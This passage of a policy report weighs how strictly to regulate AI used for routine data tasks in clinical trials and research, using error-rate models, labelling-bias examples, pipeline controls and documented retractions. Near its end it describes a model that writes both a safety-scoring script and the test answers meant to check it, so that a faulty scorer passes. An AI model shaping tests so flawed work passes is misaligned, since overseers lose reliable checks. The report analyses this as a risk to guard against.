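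Even where AI does better, these figures cover only finding and copying values, which is just part of the work at issue. They don't show how often human programmers map a unit wrongly or drop patients in a merge, the baseline needed to judge AI-written scripts. Equal error rates also may not do equal harm, because one model's mistakes are more likely to be systematic than those of fifty clerks at fifty hospitals.

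### Time saved and the cost of delay

Baser collects reports of time savings between 40% and 97% in regulatory writing, including Merck's figure for first drafts and Novo Nordisk's claim that study documentation went from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. Every figure comes from a company that used or sold the tool, and none comes from a comparison with a concurrent control group.

Comparisons with people doing the same work are available for data extraction from papers, and they disagree about the size of the saving:

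- In the comparison of 12,814 extractions, the time fell from 86.9 minutes to 14.7.
- In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, AI took about three and a half hours and cost $4.50. Manual extraction, which people did twice as a safeguard, took 32 hours and would have cost about $520 at the minimum wage. The AI's mean accuracy was 92%.
- A small pilot in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* had two medical researchers work with and without AI. With it they were 27% faster and somewhat more accurate.
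- A randomised trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, measured 27.5 minutes with AI and 34.5 without, a difference that chance could explain.

So AI probably does save time on this kind of work, though nobody should plan a budget around the 97%.

The case for light rules also rests on the harm that slow trials do to patients. If a new drug would prevent 20 deaths a month, 20 people die for each month that needless paperwork delays it. The FDA itself describes early trials as a "critical bottleneck" in a request for information about an AI pilot programme (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*). In its comments on the pilot, the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy cautioned that not every decision benefits from speed.

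How much delay a rule causes depends on when the company does the extra work. If it validates its drafting tool while patients are still taking the drug, the validation may cause no delay. Certara, a software company that Baser cites, puts the average time from locking a trial's database to approving the study report at 83 days, including about four weeks of writing. Instant drafting would save those four weeks at most, and reviewers would still need time to read the draft. The argument also assumes that the drug works. If it doesn't, or if an error has hidden harm that it causes, faster approval is worse for patients.

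### Two factual assumptions

The expected number of wrong conclusions from operational tasks is roughly

$$N \times e \times (1-c) \times s,$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks, $e$ the share with an error, $c$ the share of those errors that someone catches, and $s$ the share of uncaught errors that change a conclusion. With 10,000 tasks, errors in 2% of them, 90% caught and 1% of the rest consequential, the answer is 0.2. If people catch only half the errors and a tenth of the rest are consequential, it is 10, even though the AI is no less accurate. Light rules therefore depend on two assumptions: that errors in these tasks rarely change a conclusion, and that someone catches them.

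The COVID-19 trial supports the first assumption, and an older cancer trial supports it with an important exception. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) compared results for 533 patients before and after staff had verified all the important data. The main result, on survival, was practically identical because the errors were random. But the estimated odds ratio for tumour shrinkage with the new treatment fell from 2.45 to 1.67, mostly because the two datasets didn't contain the same CT scans. Most of the damage therefore came from missing records, which a careless merge also produces, rather than from copying errors. Garza and colleagues, however, consider the error rates for record copying high enough to affect decisions, so anyone who cites those rates to excuse AI has to explain why the human errors were harmless.

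The second assumption is part of Advarra's definition of low impact, which requires that errors be unlikely to affect participants' safety and that routine oversight readily detect and correct them. Silent errors are almost inherently hard to detect, so they fail the second condition. Supporters of light rules also rely on review in ways that are hard to reconcile. Hogan Lovells justify light treatment of drafting by having experts review all of the text, while the Duke participants say that people can't review every output. A company with a few drafts a month can review them all, but one that generates thousands of mappings and scripts has to let some through unread. Baser doubts that review would catch the errors even in outputs that people do read, and writes that workflows that rely on it to do so are "assuming away the best measured finding in this literature".

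## The case for setting strictness by what the output feeds into

Supporters of the use-based view think that a task's name is a poor guide to its risk. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high-risk under EU AI Act* (2026), a post on a law firm's blog, gives the example of an exempt system that organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it. If this clerical-sounding system records five years of experience as five months, a recruiter searching for people with at least three years won't see the applicant and will have no reason to go looking. The same mistake in a system that prepares statistics on past applicants for an annual report would hurt hardly anyone.

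### Expected harm as a product

Multiplying the expected number of wrong conclusions by the average harm $H$ of a wrong conclusion gives the expected harm:

$$N \times e \times (1-c) \times s \times H.$$

As before, $N$ is the number of tasks, $e$ the share with an error, $c$ the share of errors that someone catches, and $s$ the share of uncaught errors that change a conclusion. Knowing that a task is "data mapping" may help someone guess $e$, but not $s$ or $H$, which depend on where the output goes.

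Suppose a language model writes two scripts that convert haemoglobin results to g/L. Each has a 1% chance of containing an error, and reviewers catch half of the errors. The first script feeds an internal dashboard, where an uncaught error has a 5% chance of changing a decision and a wrong decision wastes $2,000 of staff time. The second feeds the main outcome of the anaemia trial, where an uncaught error has a 20% chance of changing the conclusion and a wrong conclusion does harm equivalent to $100 million. The expected harm is 50 cents for the first script and $100,000 for the second. The numbers are invented, but only very unusual ones would bring the two results close together.

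A low error rate isn't enough either, because high volume can offset it. A model that gets 0.1% of 100,000 tasks wrong makes 100 errors, as many as a team that gets 5% of 2,000 tasks wrong. An organisation that switches to a more accurate tool, then uses it fifty times as much because it is cheap, may end up with as many errors as before.

One step can also feed many studies. If a company writes a separate conversion script for each of 40 trials, and each script has a 1% chance of a serious error, it should expect 0.4 wrong trials. If it uses one script for all 40, the expected number is the same, but there is a 1% chance that all 40 are wrong in the same way. Someone comparing the trials might notice one odd result among 40, but probably not an error that all 40 share. The shared script takes less testing time per trial, though, since 40 hours spent testing it comes to one hour for each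 trial.

The shares $c$ and $s$ are related, so estimating them separately can badly understate the harm. Suppose a model makes 100 errors across many trials. Ninety are obvious, such as a diagnosis date in 1901, and reviewers catch 95% of them. Ten are plausible, such as a wrong unit, and reviewers catch only 20%. If 1% of the obvious errors and 30% of the plausible ones would change a conclusion when uncaught, these 100 errors lead to about 2.4 wrong conclusions. Multiplying the overall averages gives about 0.5. Anyone estimating $s$ therefore has to use the errors that reviewers miss, which are the hardest to study.

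### How an accurate labeller can hide a benefit

How much a labelling error matters depends on how the labels are used. Suppose a trial gives 2,000 patients a heart drug and another 2,000 a placebo. An AI reads the hospital notes and labels whether each patient's heart failure got worse. In truth, it got worse for 15% of the placebo group and 10% of the drug group, so the drug's benefit is 5 percentage points.

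The AI's sensitivity is 90%, meaning that it correctly labels 90% of the patients who got worse. Its specificity is 95%, meaning that it correctly labels 95% of those who didn't. If the true rate in a group is $p$, the measured rate is

$$\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1-p).$$

The table shows the resulting counts, with an extra column for a specificity of only 90% among treated patients.

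| | Controls, specificity 95% | Treated, specificity 95% | Treated, specificity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who got worse | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, labelled as worse | 270 | 180 | 180 |
| Others wrongly labelled as worse | 85 | 90 | 180 |
| Measured rate | 17.75% | 13.5% | 18% |

With the same specificity in both groups, the measured benefit is 17.75 − 13.5 = 4.25 points. Errors like these always multiply the true difference by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0.85 here. The drug still looks helpful, but the trial would need about 67% more patients to have the same chance of detecting the benefit.

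If specificity is 90% in the treated group only, the measured rate is 18% in that group and 17.75% in the other. The benefit disappears, and the drug looks very slightly harmful. Yet the AI's overall accuracy drops only from 94.4% to 92.1%, so a company that required 90% accuracy on a random sample of notes would accept it in both cases.

Specificity could differ in this way if the drug made some patients' ankles swell. Swollen ankles are also a symptom of heart failure, so the AI would raise more false alarms among treated patients. Hiding the group assignments from the AI wouldn't prevent this, because the swelling would still be in the notes.

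Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a similar problem with 10,000 patient records. In their simulation, a new antibiotic multiplies the odds of an adverse event by about 2.7 (converted from the log-odds in the paper). They compared three labellers:

- The first flipped 15% of labels at random, so it was 85% accurate. The estimated odds ratio was about 1.9.
- The second was 93.6% accurate but missed 25% of the events among patients on the new drug and only 1% among the others. The estimate was about 1.4, which makes the drug look much safer than it is.
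- The third was 93.8% accurate but missed 30% of the events in the comparison group and 3% among patients on the new drug. The estimate was about 4.2.

The least accurate of the three labellers came closest to the truth, but a rule that only sets a minimum accuracy would have rejected it and accepted the other two.

Yang and Wang also had eight language models relabel the data from two published studies. The first was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 young pupils. Human graders had scored the essays, and the programme's effect was 0.44. With the models' scores, the effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the effect closest to the original. The second study had found that Russian state television was more likely to mention the country's officials alongside good economic news than bad. Some models reproduced this finding,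 but two of the eight reversed it.

These re-analyses show that a researcher can change a result a great deal by choosing a different labelling model, a choice many would consider a technical detail. They can't show which answer is right, because some of the models are small, dated open-weight ones and the original human labels also contain errors.

The right check for a model's output depends on how the output will be used, and a spot check may miss errors that matter for that use. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) used a language model to label LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, then estimated how much more remote jobs pay. The labels passed a precision check, which tests whether the jobs labelled remote really are remote. But the model had labelled many of the better-paid remote jobs as not remote, which a precision check can't detect, so the estimated pay gap was nearly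 40% too small. Auditing a sample from both groups corrected the estimate, whereas collecting more postings would not have. The precision check would have been enough for someone who only wanted a list of remote jobs to apply for.

### Data cascades

Before language models did much of the routine data work, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) described how early data errors spread. The Google researchers interviewed 53 people who build AI for areas such as health, farming and wildlife conservation in India, the United States and four African countries. They coined the term "data cascades" for "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues". Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% two or more in a single project.

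In one case, a team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. When patrollers disputed the predictions, the team learned that most past attacks were missing from its data. Following the model could have concentrated patrols in some areas and moved the poaching to others. In another case, models for detecting eye disease had learned from clean images and failed on real ones with small specks of dust. Some of the most severe cascades took two to three years to surface. Teams had few ways to measure the quality of a dataset, so they watched the accuracy of the whole system instead.

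Sambasivan and colleagues blame this partly on the low status of data work. AI developers tend to see it as "operational", while building models brings publications and jobs. The FDA uses the same word in its exclusion, and in both cases the term describes work by its place in the organisation rather than by what depends on it.

The 92% figure can't show how often a given dataset causes harm, because the researchers found some participants through personal contacts and asked participants about their experiences. The interviews were also about flawed data going into AI, not AI errors going into data. The paper recommends better incentives, training and tools for data work, not a legal rule. It supports the premise of the use-based view, that organisations neglect early steps whose errors can do serious harm, more than it supports any particular way of regulating them.

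### Critics of exemptions by task

Wachter (2024) recounts in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* that earlier drafts of the EU's AI Act made a system high-risk by default if its developer built it for one of the listed areas. The European Parliament and the member states then added the four exemptions, although the Parliament's own legal office had criticised the idea. Amnesty International's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* urged legislators to restore the original use-based rule.

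Wachter calls the exemptions "very vague and far reaching" and would have preferred a clear rule that assigns risk by intended use. Authorities may lack the time and resources to check providers' self-assessments. Wachter also criticises the high-risk list for leaving out science, including experiments, drug discovery and hypothesis testing. Removing the exemptions would therefore bring the payslip reader back under the high-risk rules, but the anaemia trial would still fall outside them.

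Outsiders may now learn less about exempt systems than they would have under the original Act. The AI Omnibus, the package of amendments that postponed the high-risk rules, still requires providers to register exempt systems. But it reduced the information they must upload to the public database, according to *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

CDT Europe, another digital rights organisation, wants the Commission to consider influence as well as the type of task. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, it argues that a system that materially influences decisions should stay high-risk even if it seems to meet one of the four conditions. Article 6(3) of the Act, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), offers a basis for this. It describes exempt systems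 as ones that pose no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". However, the Commission's draft does not require a separate assessment of influence. Under CDT Europe's proposal, the provider of the CV system would have to consider who drops out of the search results.

A rule based on task names also gives people a reason to divide their work into smaller tasks. A company could split the scoring of job applicants among ten AI tools that each perform a narrow procedural task. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's rule on combined systems is meant to prevent this.

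In comments reported by Al-Faruque, the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy identified a gap in the FDA's draft, whose examples highlight "risk to patients rather than risk to the information presented" in support of a decision. A tenfold unit error in the anaemia trial doesn't injure any patient during the trial, but it gives the FDA wrong information, and patients are harmed later if the FDA approves the drug because of it. A company that considers only direct risk to patients could easily rate the unit conversion as harmless.

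The National Health Council, an umbrella group for American patient organisations, applied similar reasoning to drug discovery, which the FDA's draft also excludes. It accepts that the FDA shouldn't oversee discovery tools directly. But if a company uses an AI-derived discovery finding to support a regulatory decision, the council wants that finding to meet appropriate validation standards. This is a simple version of the use-based view, because the requirements become stricter when someone relies on the output for a decision. The council also asks companies to report differences in a model's sensitivity and specificity between relevant groups of patients. If companies compared treated patients with controls in this way, they would discover the problem in the heart drug example.

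### If everything feeds something

The main objection to the use-based view is that nearly every task feeds into something important. In the anaemia trial, even an AI that books appointments can affect the result, because a patient who comes in week fourteen instead of week twelve contributes a late measurement. If any connection to a conclusion required strict validation, the company with 50 uses of AI would again have to spend 20 hours on each. Such a rule would also defeat the purpose of a high-risk category, whose scope the European Commission describes as "limited and proportionate".

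Supporters can reply that influence and the chance of noticing an error are both matters of degree. The FDA's draft already grades influence. Its risk rating combines how much the decision depends on the AI (model influence) with how bad a wrong decision would be (decision consequence). For the AI that checks drug vials, the consequence is high because wrongly filled vials could lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, so the AI's influence is low and the FDA rates the overall risk as medium. For the AI that decides which patients can go home after a dose, both ratings are high because the company would use no other evidence and a patient could have a life-threatening reaction at home.

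These two ratings correspond roughly to $s$ and $H$ in the product. The FDA mentions in a footnote that some risk management tools also consider detectability, which corresponds to $c$. The appointment tool and the unit conversion look very different on all three. Each visit has a date, so anyone can count the late visits and rerun the analysis without them. A wrongly converted haemoglobin value may look like any other, and the trial's main result is an average of haemoglobin values. A company could reasonably give the appointment tool a quick check and test the conversion thoroughly, although both feed the same result. This doesn't establish whether anyone could do the same for thousands of tasks at a bearable cost.

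However, the grades depend on guesses, and the guess about detection matters most when a company believes it catches nearly all errors. Expected harm is proportional to $1-c$, where $c$ is the fraction of errors caught, so if a company believes its reviewers catch 99% of errors and they actually catch 90%, the harm is ten times what it expects. A company can estimate $c$ more reliably when the check is an independent measurement, such as weighing a vial, than when a colleague reads through the same script.

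An output's use can also change after someone has decided how strictly to check it. Many of the developers whom Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed had built AI on data that others had collected for different purposes, such as migration surveys. A company might likewise have an AI label side effects for an internal dashboard, check the labels quickly because little depends on the dashboard, and two years later use them in a safety report to the FDA. The quick check was enough for the dashboard, but for the safety report someone has to know how lightly the labels were checked and test them again, so the record of the first check has to stay with the data.

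## The case for checking the pipeline whoever or whatever did the work

Supporters of the pipeline view would want the same record of past checks if a person had labelled the side effects. They care whether someone verified the result, and they think separate tiers for AI are the wrong approach. A tired programmer can leave the 40 early withdrawals out of the anaemia trial as easily as a language model can, and the regulator sees the same inflated benefit of 1.25 in either case.

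A rule that applies only to AI-assisted work also depends on people admitting where they used AI. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026), who develop nuclear simulation software at Idaho National Laboratory, argue that restricting AI in scientific work would lead people to hide their use of it rather than stop. A programmer who must spend 20 hours validating an AI-written script, but none validating a handwritten one, has a reason to keep quiet about the AI. Requiring the same checks for both scripts removes that reason.

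Rules for AI can also miss ordinary software. The benefits office's script that used > instead of >= arguably isn't an AI system under the EU's AI Act, but a rule for every program used to decide claims would cover it.

### How the controls work

In double programming, two people write the same analysis from one written specification, and the second programmer doesn't look at the first one's code. Software then compares the two outputs value by value. If one program drops the patients who withdrew early and the other keeps them, one dataset has 160 treated patients and the other 200, and the programmers have to find out why.

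A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but not which program is right. Both programs can also be wrong when they agree. Suppose each programmer makes a serious silent error in 2% of analyses. If their errors are independent, both go wrong in about 0.04% of analyses, and often in different ways that the comparison would reveal. But if half of each programmer's errors come from unclear specifications that both misread in the same way, about 1% of analyses are wrong and still pass. These are common-cause errors, which appear in two supposedly independent checks because the checks share a source. A language model that writes both programs is another shared source.

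Data lineage is a record of where each value came from. For a baseline haemoglobin of 112 g/L, it might show that the hospital's file had 11.2 g/dL in row 87 and that version 3 of the conversion script multiplied it by ten. Lineage is mainly useful after someone has found an error, because it shows which other patients' values version 3 converted and which tables need recalculating. But a dropped patient leaves no value to trace, so programmers also need to count patients before and after each step. If 400 go into a merge and 360 come out, someone has to account for the other 40.

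A known-answer test runs the program on data for which the correct result is already known. For example, a tester could invent three patients: two who finish treatment and gain 1 and 2 g/dL, and one who stops early and gains nothing. The average gain should be 1 g/dL, but a program that drops the patient who stopped early will print 1.5.

Bhave and colleagues rely heavily on such tests for TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through the materials of a fusion reactor. More than 38 test cases compare the program's output with exact mathematical solutions or laboratory measurements. They require every change to the program to pass every test, and they point out that the tests expose errors whether a person or an AI made them.

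Automated tests can miss mistakes. When an AI agent added a model from a published paper to TMAP8, an ambiguity in the paper led it to leave out a term, and the program overestimated how much tritium stays trapped. Automated checks alone didn't reveal the mistake, and it took a human reviewer and extensive further testing to find it.

A locked analysis plan deals with choices rather than bugs. Before anyone on the team sees which patients got the drug, the statisticians write down which patients to count, which outcome to use and how to handle missing values. Later changes need a dated amendment. If the plan for the anaemia trial is to count everyone who received a dose, a program that counts only those who finished is wrong, whoever wrote it. Without a plan, the programmer could defend either version, or run both and keep the more favourable result. A program can still depart from the plan,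 so someone has to compare the two.

The last control is for an outsider, such as a journal or a colleague, to run the scripts on the same data before publication, using a different computer, and compare the output with the numbers in the manuscript. This can expose a missing file, a step done by hand, or a table left over from an earlier version of the data. But it can't catch a faulty merge, because the same code run on the same data will produce 1.25 again.

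### Good clinical practice and factors critical to quality

Regulators already apply this view to clinical trials. ICH, a council in which drug regulators and industry agree on common guidelines, publishes E6(R3), the standard for running trials. The FDA (2025) issued the standard's principles and first annex as final guidance in September 2025, and the EU's current text, EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), dates from July 2026.

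SelectScience's *International Council for Harmonization updates Good Clinical Practice guideline* reports that, under the updated guideline, companies should document how they checked their statistical programming and keep the analysis traceable. A company can do both, or fail to, whether a person or a model wrote the code.

Under the guideline, companies should identify the factors that are critical to quality, meaning those that matter most for protecting participants and getting reliable results, and concentrate on them rather than check everything equally. MRCT Center's *Good Clinical Practice in Practice* (2026), a set of answers from a webinar on the guideline, makes a case for naming these factors in the trial's protocol, since teams have to consider them at that stage anyway. In the anaemia trial, the factors would surely include the haemoglobin measurements at baseline and week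 twelve, and every script that handles those measurements would get a close check.

One webinar participant was surprised that some criteria for admitting patients should get more emphasis than others, because a laboratory value that seems minor could turn out to be critical. The same worry applies to data, since a team may not consider the table of early withdrawals critical until someone has left it out.

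### Computer software assurance

FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) is the regulator's fullest account of how to grade software regardless of who or what does the work. The guidance is for another industry, medical devices, whose manufacturers have to validate the software they use in production and quality management. The FDA applies one risk framework to AI tools, data analytics, automated workflows and cloud computing.

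For each function of a program, a company works out what would happen if it failed. If a reasonably foreseeable failure, even an unlikely one, could cause a quality problem that compromises safety, the function is high-risk, and the company should test it in proportion to the harm the device could do. This standard is stricter than the looser reading of "impact" in the FDA's draft on AI.

Spreadsheets are covered as well. If staff just type in the time and temperature of a curing process, the company may only need to assess the vendor and install the software properly. If someone adds a formula that calculates statistics to monitor the process, the company might have to validate the formula.

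Another of the FDA's examples is a program that looks for trends in a company's data. The functions that connect to databases and keep the data intact are high-risk because bad data could hide a quality problem that affects safety, so they get stricter tests despite seeming clerical. The functions that join tables, run statistics and print reports aren't high-risk, because the company doesn't base quality decisions on the reports. But elsewhere the FDA lists functions that process, store or organise data among those that generally aren't high-risk. A company could cite either passage for a tool that converts units, so it would still have to work out what depends on the converted values.

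A later human check can lower the rating. Software that orders and delivers materials to the production line is an intermediate risk if a qualified person inspects the materials before use, and a high risk if the software also does the inspection. This is reasonable for a labeled box of parts but less convincing for a column of 10,000 converted laboratory values, where an inspector may not be able to see an error.

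The FDA also recommends keeping a short record, even for low-risk functions, that includes the intended use, the risk analysis and who did the assessment. But a record can't make up for a weak test. In the FDA's sample record, a tester accidentally types text into a number field, the spreadsheet immediately shows an error, and the company adds a rule that allows only numbers. That rule would still accept a number in the wrong unit.

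None of this guidance applies to clinical trials, but a planned supplement might. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that the FDA's drug centre added a supplement to its agenda in July 2026 on software assurance for AI-based systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations. The supplement was not on FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026) in February.

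The supplement doesn't appear to have come out. It isn't in FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* (2026), which runs to 20 October, and there was no sign of it by 5 December. The centre isn't obliged to publish everything on its agenda. The supplement's subject suggests it will give extra advice on AI within a general framework, which most supporters of the pipeline view could accept. It is unknown whether it will cover a language model that writes a mapping script or only AI that runs as part of the trial's own systems.

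### Lighter for AI, stricter for everything else

Supporters of the pipeline view agree with supporters of light rules that AI needs no special regime. But supporters of light rules infer from human clerks' errors that AI deserves no more scrutiny than clerks get, while supporters of the pipeline view infer that the clerks need checking too. They would apply the same tests to a spreadsheet that a statistician built in 2014 as to a script that a model wrote this morning, if both feed the trial's main outcome.

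Checking the whole pipeline takes a lot more work than checking only the uses of AI. The company with 1,000 hours to validate 50 uses of AI may also have 150 scripts and spreadsheets that people wrote. An even split would give each of the 200 only five hours, so the company has to decide which ones matter most. At that point the pipeline view is nearly the same as the use-based view. ICH's factors critical to quality and the FDA's process risk are both ways of grading work by what depends on it. The remaining dispute is whether using AI should trigger any requirement of its own.

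Bhave and colleagues apply the same tests to everyone's work, but they think AI involvement should trigger a few extra checks. They want developers to disclose how much AI contributed to each change and to keep logs of the agent's sessions. The logs proved useful only in full, because AI-written summaries shortened or obscured how the agent had made its decisions. They also want review to become stricter as AI does more of the work, and they require a human other than the author, not an AI reviewer, to verify the software. Their two main reasons for the extra checks are that similar models may write both the code and its tests, so the two can fail together, and that agents can produce code faster than people can review it.

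A strict supporter of the pipeline view could put most of this in terms that don't single out AI. The rule could be that whoever writes the test must not share a source with whoever wrote the code, which would also rule out two colleagues who copy from the same template. But to apply that rule, the company has to know which model wrote what, so it still needs a record of AI use.

### Pipelines without controls

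Checks on the pipeline can replace rules for AI only where someone does the checking. A drug company expects a regulator to look at its data and code, but most academic researchers have no equivalent reviewer. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) cites an estimate of 10,000 research software engineers worldwide for a research community of millions. Scientists without specialist training write most research code and rarely have access to expert review. In a survey of 868 scientists who program, most said their training was inadequate for the software they had to develop, and few used practices such as testing and code review. In another study that Samsonau cites, researchers could reproduce the computations in only 26% of the articles they examined from the journal *Science*.

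Samsonau also built a tool that uses a small language model to look for 66 kinds of mistake in scientific code, and ran it on published papers that apply machine learning to other sciences. A larger model confirmed at least one problem in 24 of the 32 papers with self-contained code in the first sample, and in 12 of 17 in a second sample. No person verified the problems, and only 5 of the 85 confirmed in the first sample were in the most serious class, which includes letting test data leak into a model's training. Many of the others, such as slow loops or results that vary slightly between runs, don't necessarily make a paper wrong. Still, a second programmer or an outside run would probably have caught some of the problems before publication.

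These rules don't cover policy analysis or AI evaluation either. ICH's guideline applies to clinical trials and the FDA's software guidance applies to device makers, so neither covers a ministry's spreadsheet for forecasting the cost of a benefit or an AI laboratory's scripts for scoring its safety tests. The ministry and the laboratory may check their work carefully, but an outsider can't assume they do. If lawmakers exempted AI in these fields on the ground that the pipeline is what matters, the fields could be left with no required checks.

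Supporters can answer that lawmakers should then require the controls, and AI is making some of them faster. Bhave and colleagues report that a test case for TMAP8 used to take an experienced developer four to five days, while a developer who knew little about the physical model finished a similar one with an agent in about six hours, though they didn't run a controlled comparison. Samsonau's tool scans a file in one to two and a half minutes on a single graphics card, although only 54% of its warnings in the second sample were correct.

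Some useful tests are simple to run. Suppose a laboratory's scoring script reads only the first 1,000 characters of each answer, so it marks an answer as harmless if the dangerous instructions come later. Running the script on 20 long answers that experts have already judged dangerous would reveal the fault within minutes. But if one model writes both the script and the test answers, it might make every answer shorter than 1,000 characters, and the script would pass despite the fault.

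## How often pipeline errors have changed conclusions

Some well-documented mistakes in routine tasks have changed conclusions, though supporters of light rules assume this is rare and that $s$ in the formula for expected harm is therefore small. The best-known cases show that a mistake in converting or labelling data can spread widely and persist for a long time. They are no guide to how often AI errs, because people or ordinary software made those mistakes.

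### Mirror-image proteins

Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute worked out the shapes of two bacterial transporters, proteins that help cells resist antibiotics and cancer drugs. To find a protein's shape, crystallographers fire X-rays at a crystal of it and record thousands of spots. The spots come in pairs, and small differences in brightness within a pair help distinguish the structure from its mirror image.

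Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, traces the error to the group's own data conversion program. When the program turned the brightness readings into the numbers that later steps need, it swapped the two members of each pair, which reversed the sign of every difference without changing its size.

The later steps did not reveal the error. Jeffrey, a crystallographer at Princeton, deliberately made the same swap in data from two other proteins. The usual quality scores hardly changed, and the resulting maps were as clear as the correct ones, only mirrored. The building blocks of natural proteins have one handedness and don't fit a mirrored map, so someone would probably have noticed the error in higher-resolution data. But Chang's first structure had a resolution of 4.5 ångströms, too coarse to show the mismatch easily. When the model fitted the data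 poorly, the group blamed disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the model at once, which lowered a key error score by 7 percentage points. Jeffrey thinks the earlier structures then biased how the group interpreted the data for the later ones.

Chang's group retracted five papers in 2006 and 2007. Gawrylewski reports in *Retractions unsettle structural bio* that other papers had cited them 729 times. Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher had exposed the problem in September 2006, five years after the first faulty paper, by publishing a sharper structure of a related protein. Some researchers had doubted Chang's structures from the start. Christopher Higgins, who studied the same family of proteins, told Gawrylewski that his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". Outsiders had little material to check, since the program's source code wasn't available and the public database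 held only partial coordinates for some of the structures.

### The Duke cancer signatures

At Duke University, Anil Potti and colleagues used gene activity in laboratory-grown cancer cells to predict which chemotherapy would work for a patient. The method needs a list that matches each measurement to a gene, and labels that show which cells a drug kills. Some of the gene lists were off by one row, so they named the genes next to the ones the analysis had picked. For some drugs, the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" were reversed. A test built on reversed labels would recommend a drug to the patients whose tumours are most likely to resist it.

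The published descriptions gave too little detail for a reader to see any of this. Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, biostatisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, had to reconstruct the analyses from the raw data and the published results. Their paper, *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (2010), needed seven supplementary reports for the work on drug combinations alone.

Their first published objections appeared in November 2007. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), Duke launched three trials between October 2007 and April 2008 that used the tests to choose chemotherapy for patients with lung or breast cancer. In July 2010 more than 30 statisticians and bioinformatics scientists wrote to the director of the National Cancer Institute about the tests, and Duke ended the trials later that year. So most of the patients' exposure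 came after outsiders had published the errors they found.

The case involved misconduct as well as silent error. In November 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had committed research misconduct, as HHS's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) records. The finding includes falsified data sets on which the trials were based, according to the Duke Chronicle's *New Office of Research Integrity report clear* (2015). Potti neither admitted nor denied guilt, Bloomberg Law's *Patients, Researchers Demand Further Prosecution in Duke Case* (2015) reports. Nobody can say how much of the false promise came from slipped rows and how much from falsified data, but the slipped rows were real and got through peer review at leading journals.

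### Reversed groups in a trial of lung care

The next case involves no misconduct. A trial at a Johns Hopkins hospital in Baltimore tested whether support from specially trained nurses could keep people with COPD, a chronic lung disease, out of hospital. The data listed each of the 240 patients in group 1 or group 2. While preparing the data for analysis, someone recoded the groups as 0 and 1 and got the codes the wrong way round.

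Every later step ran correctly, but on swapped groups. In November 2018 the team reported in *JAMA* that patients in the programme had an average of 0.72 hospital stays and emergency visits for COPD over six months, against 1.40 for patients with usual care. The two figures were reversed. As in the anaemia example, all the labels were swapped, but here the swap made an apparent harm look like a benefit. The result probably raised few suspicions because people expect extra support to help the sick.

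The trial's researchers found and reported the mistake. *JAMA* retracted the paper in October 2019 and replaced it with a corrected version. A hospital that copied the programme in the eleven months between publication and retraction would have been relying on evidence that actually pointed towards more emergency visits.

### Chemistry scripts that depended on the computer

In 2014 chemists at the University of Minnesota published scripts that help identify a molecule by comparing its measured magnetic resonance signals with calculated ones. For each shape the molecule can take, the scripts read one file with its energy and another with its calculated signals, and paired the files by their position in a list. This works if the list is sorted, but the Python function that produced it returns files in whatever order the operating system supplies. On some computers, the scripts therefore combined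 the energy of one shape with the signals of another.

In one test, the same input gave 173.2 on Windows 10 and on an older Mac system, 172.7 on a newer Mac system and 172.4 on a version of Linux. The differences are below 1%, but chemists choose between candidate molecules on differences of about this size. A laboratory that always used the same computer would get the same answer each time, so repeating the calculation there would not reveal the problem. Yuheng Luo, a graduate student at the University of Hawaii, found it in 2019, after it had lasted five years, while working on compounds from a cyanobacterium.

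Roughly 150 papers had cited the scripts by then. Nobody knows how many of them, if any, identified the wrong molecule, because that depends on which computer each laboratory used and how close the candidates were. The case is therefore only weak evidence that the error changed conclusions, though the evidence that it changed numbers is firm.

### England's missing Covid cases

In autumn 2020 Public Health England used an automated process to copy positive Covid test results from laboratories into spreadsheets for the national dashboard and contact tracers. The process used an old Excel format that holds 65,536 rows. Each result took up several rows, so a spreadsheet could hold only about 1,400 cases, and the process left out any beyond that. It left out 15,841 cases between 25 September and 2 October.

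The files opened normally, and the daily totals were plausible but too low in a week when officials were watching for signs that the epidemic was slowing. People who had tested positive still got their results, but for days nobody notified their contacts. The agency found the fault itself on the night of 2 October and added the missing cases over the weekend, which made the daily totals jump.

The economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber used the accident to study contact tracing. They compared areas where many cases had gone missing with similar areas where few had, and estimated that the delay led to more than 125,000 additional infections and over 1,500 deaths. This estimate is much less certain than the count of lost cases, because it assumes the areas were otherwise alike and includes people infected several steps down the chain of transmission.

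### Climate damages and Uzbekistan

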